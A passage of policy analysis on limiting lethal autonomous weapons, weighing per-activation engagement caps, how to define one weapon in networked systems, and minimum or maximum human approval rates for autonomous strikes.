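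The cap does far more to limit the worst case. It reduces the maximum number of wrongful engagements per launch from 200 to 50, whatever is wrong with the software. It also creates a pause after each drone's first attack, when somebody can check what the missile hit. The pause protects civilians only if somebody does check, because a drone that mistakes a bus for a tank will log it as a tank.

The cap has no effect on single-use munitions, which can attack only once. An army could launch 60,000 of them without breaking it and hit as many as 60,000 wrong targets. Any cap meant to cover such weapons has to limit how many are in the air at once.

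A cap per activation also needs a rule about what counts as one weapon. The wording the Geneva group adopted in September covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari points out that one sensor in a network may find a target, another may confirm it and a third device may attack it, and the combination can change with the circumstances. It may therefore be impossible to determine in advance which parts make up the weapon. If 50 drones share one targeting program, a cap of one engagement per weapon could permit 50 attacks or only one.

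Slowing down each engagement can also limit volume. ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before each autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for time-critical defensive systems. A drone that waits for approval is no longer autonomous in the sense used here, and ARI intends semi-autonomous operation to be the default.

The proposed five-second minimum is too short to restrict volume much. One operator could still approve 720 attacks an hour, and could approve all 1,640 engagements in the campaign in less than two and a half hours. ARI worries that operators with even less time would become a rubber stamp, but the Israeli officer who checked Lavender's names spent 20 seconds on each and still verified little beyond the target's sex. A maximum number of approvals per operator per hour would limit volume more directly. If the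 maximum were ten, an army would need 100 operators on duty to carry out 1,000 attacks in an hour.
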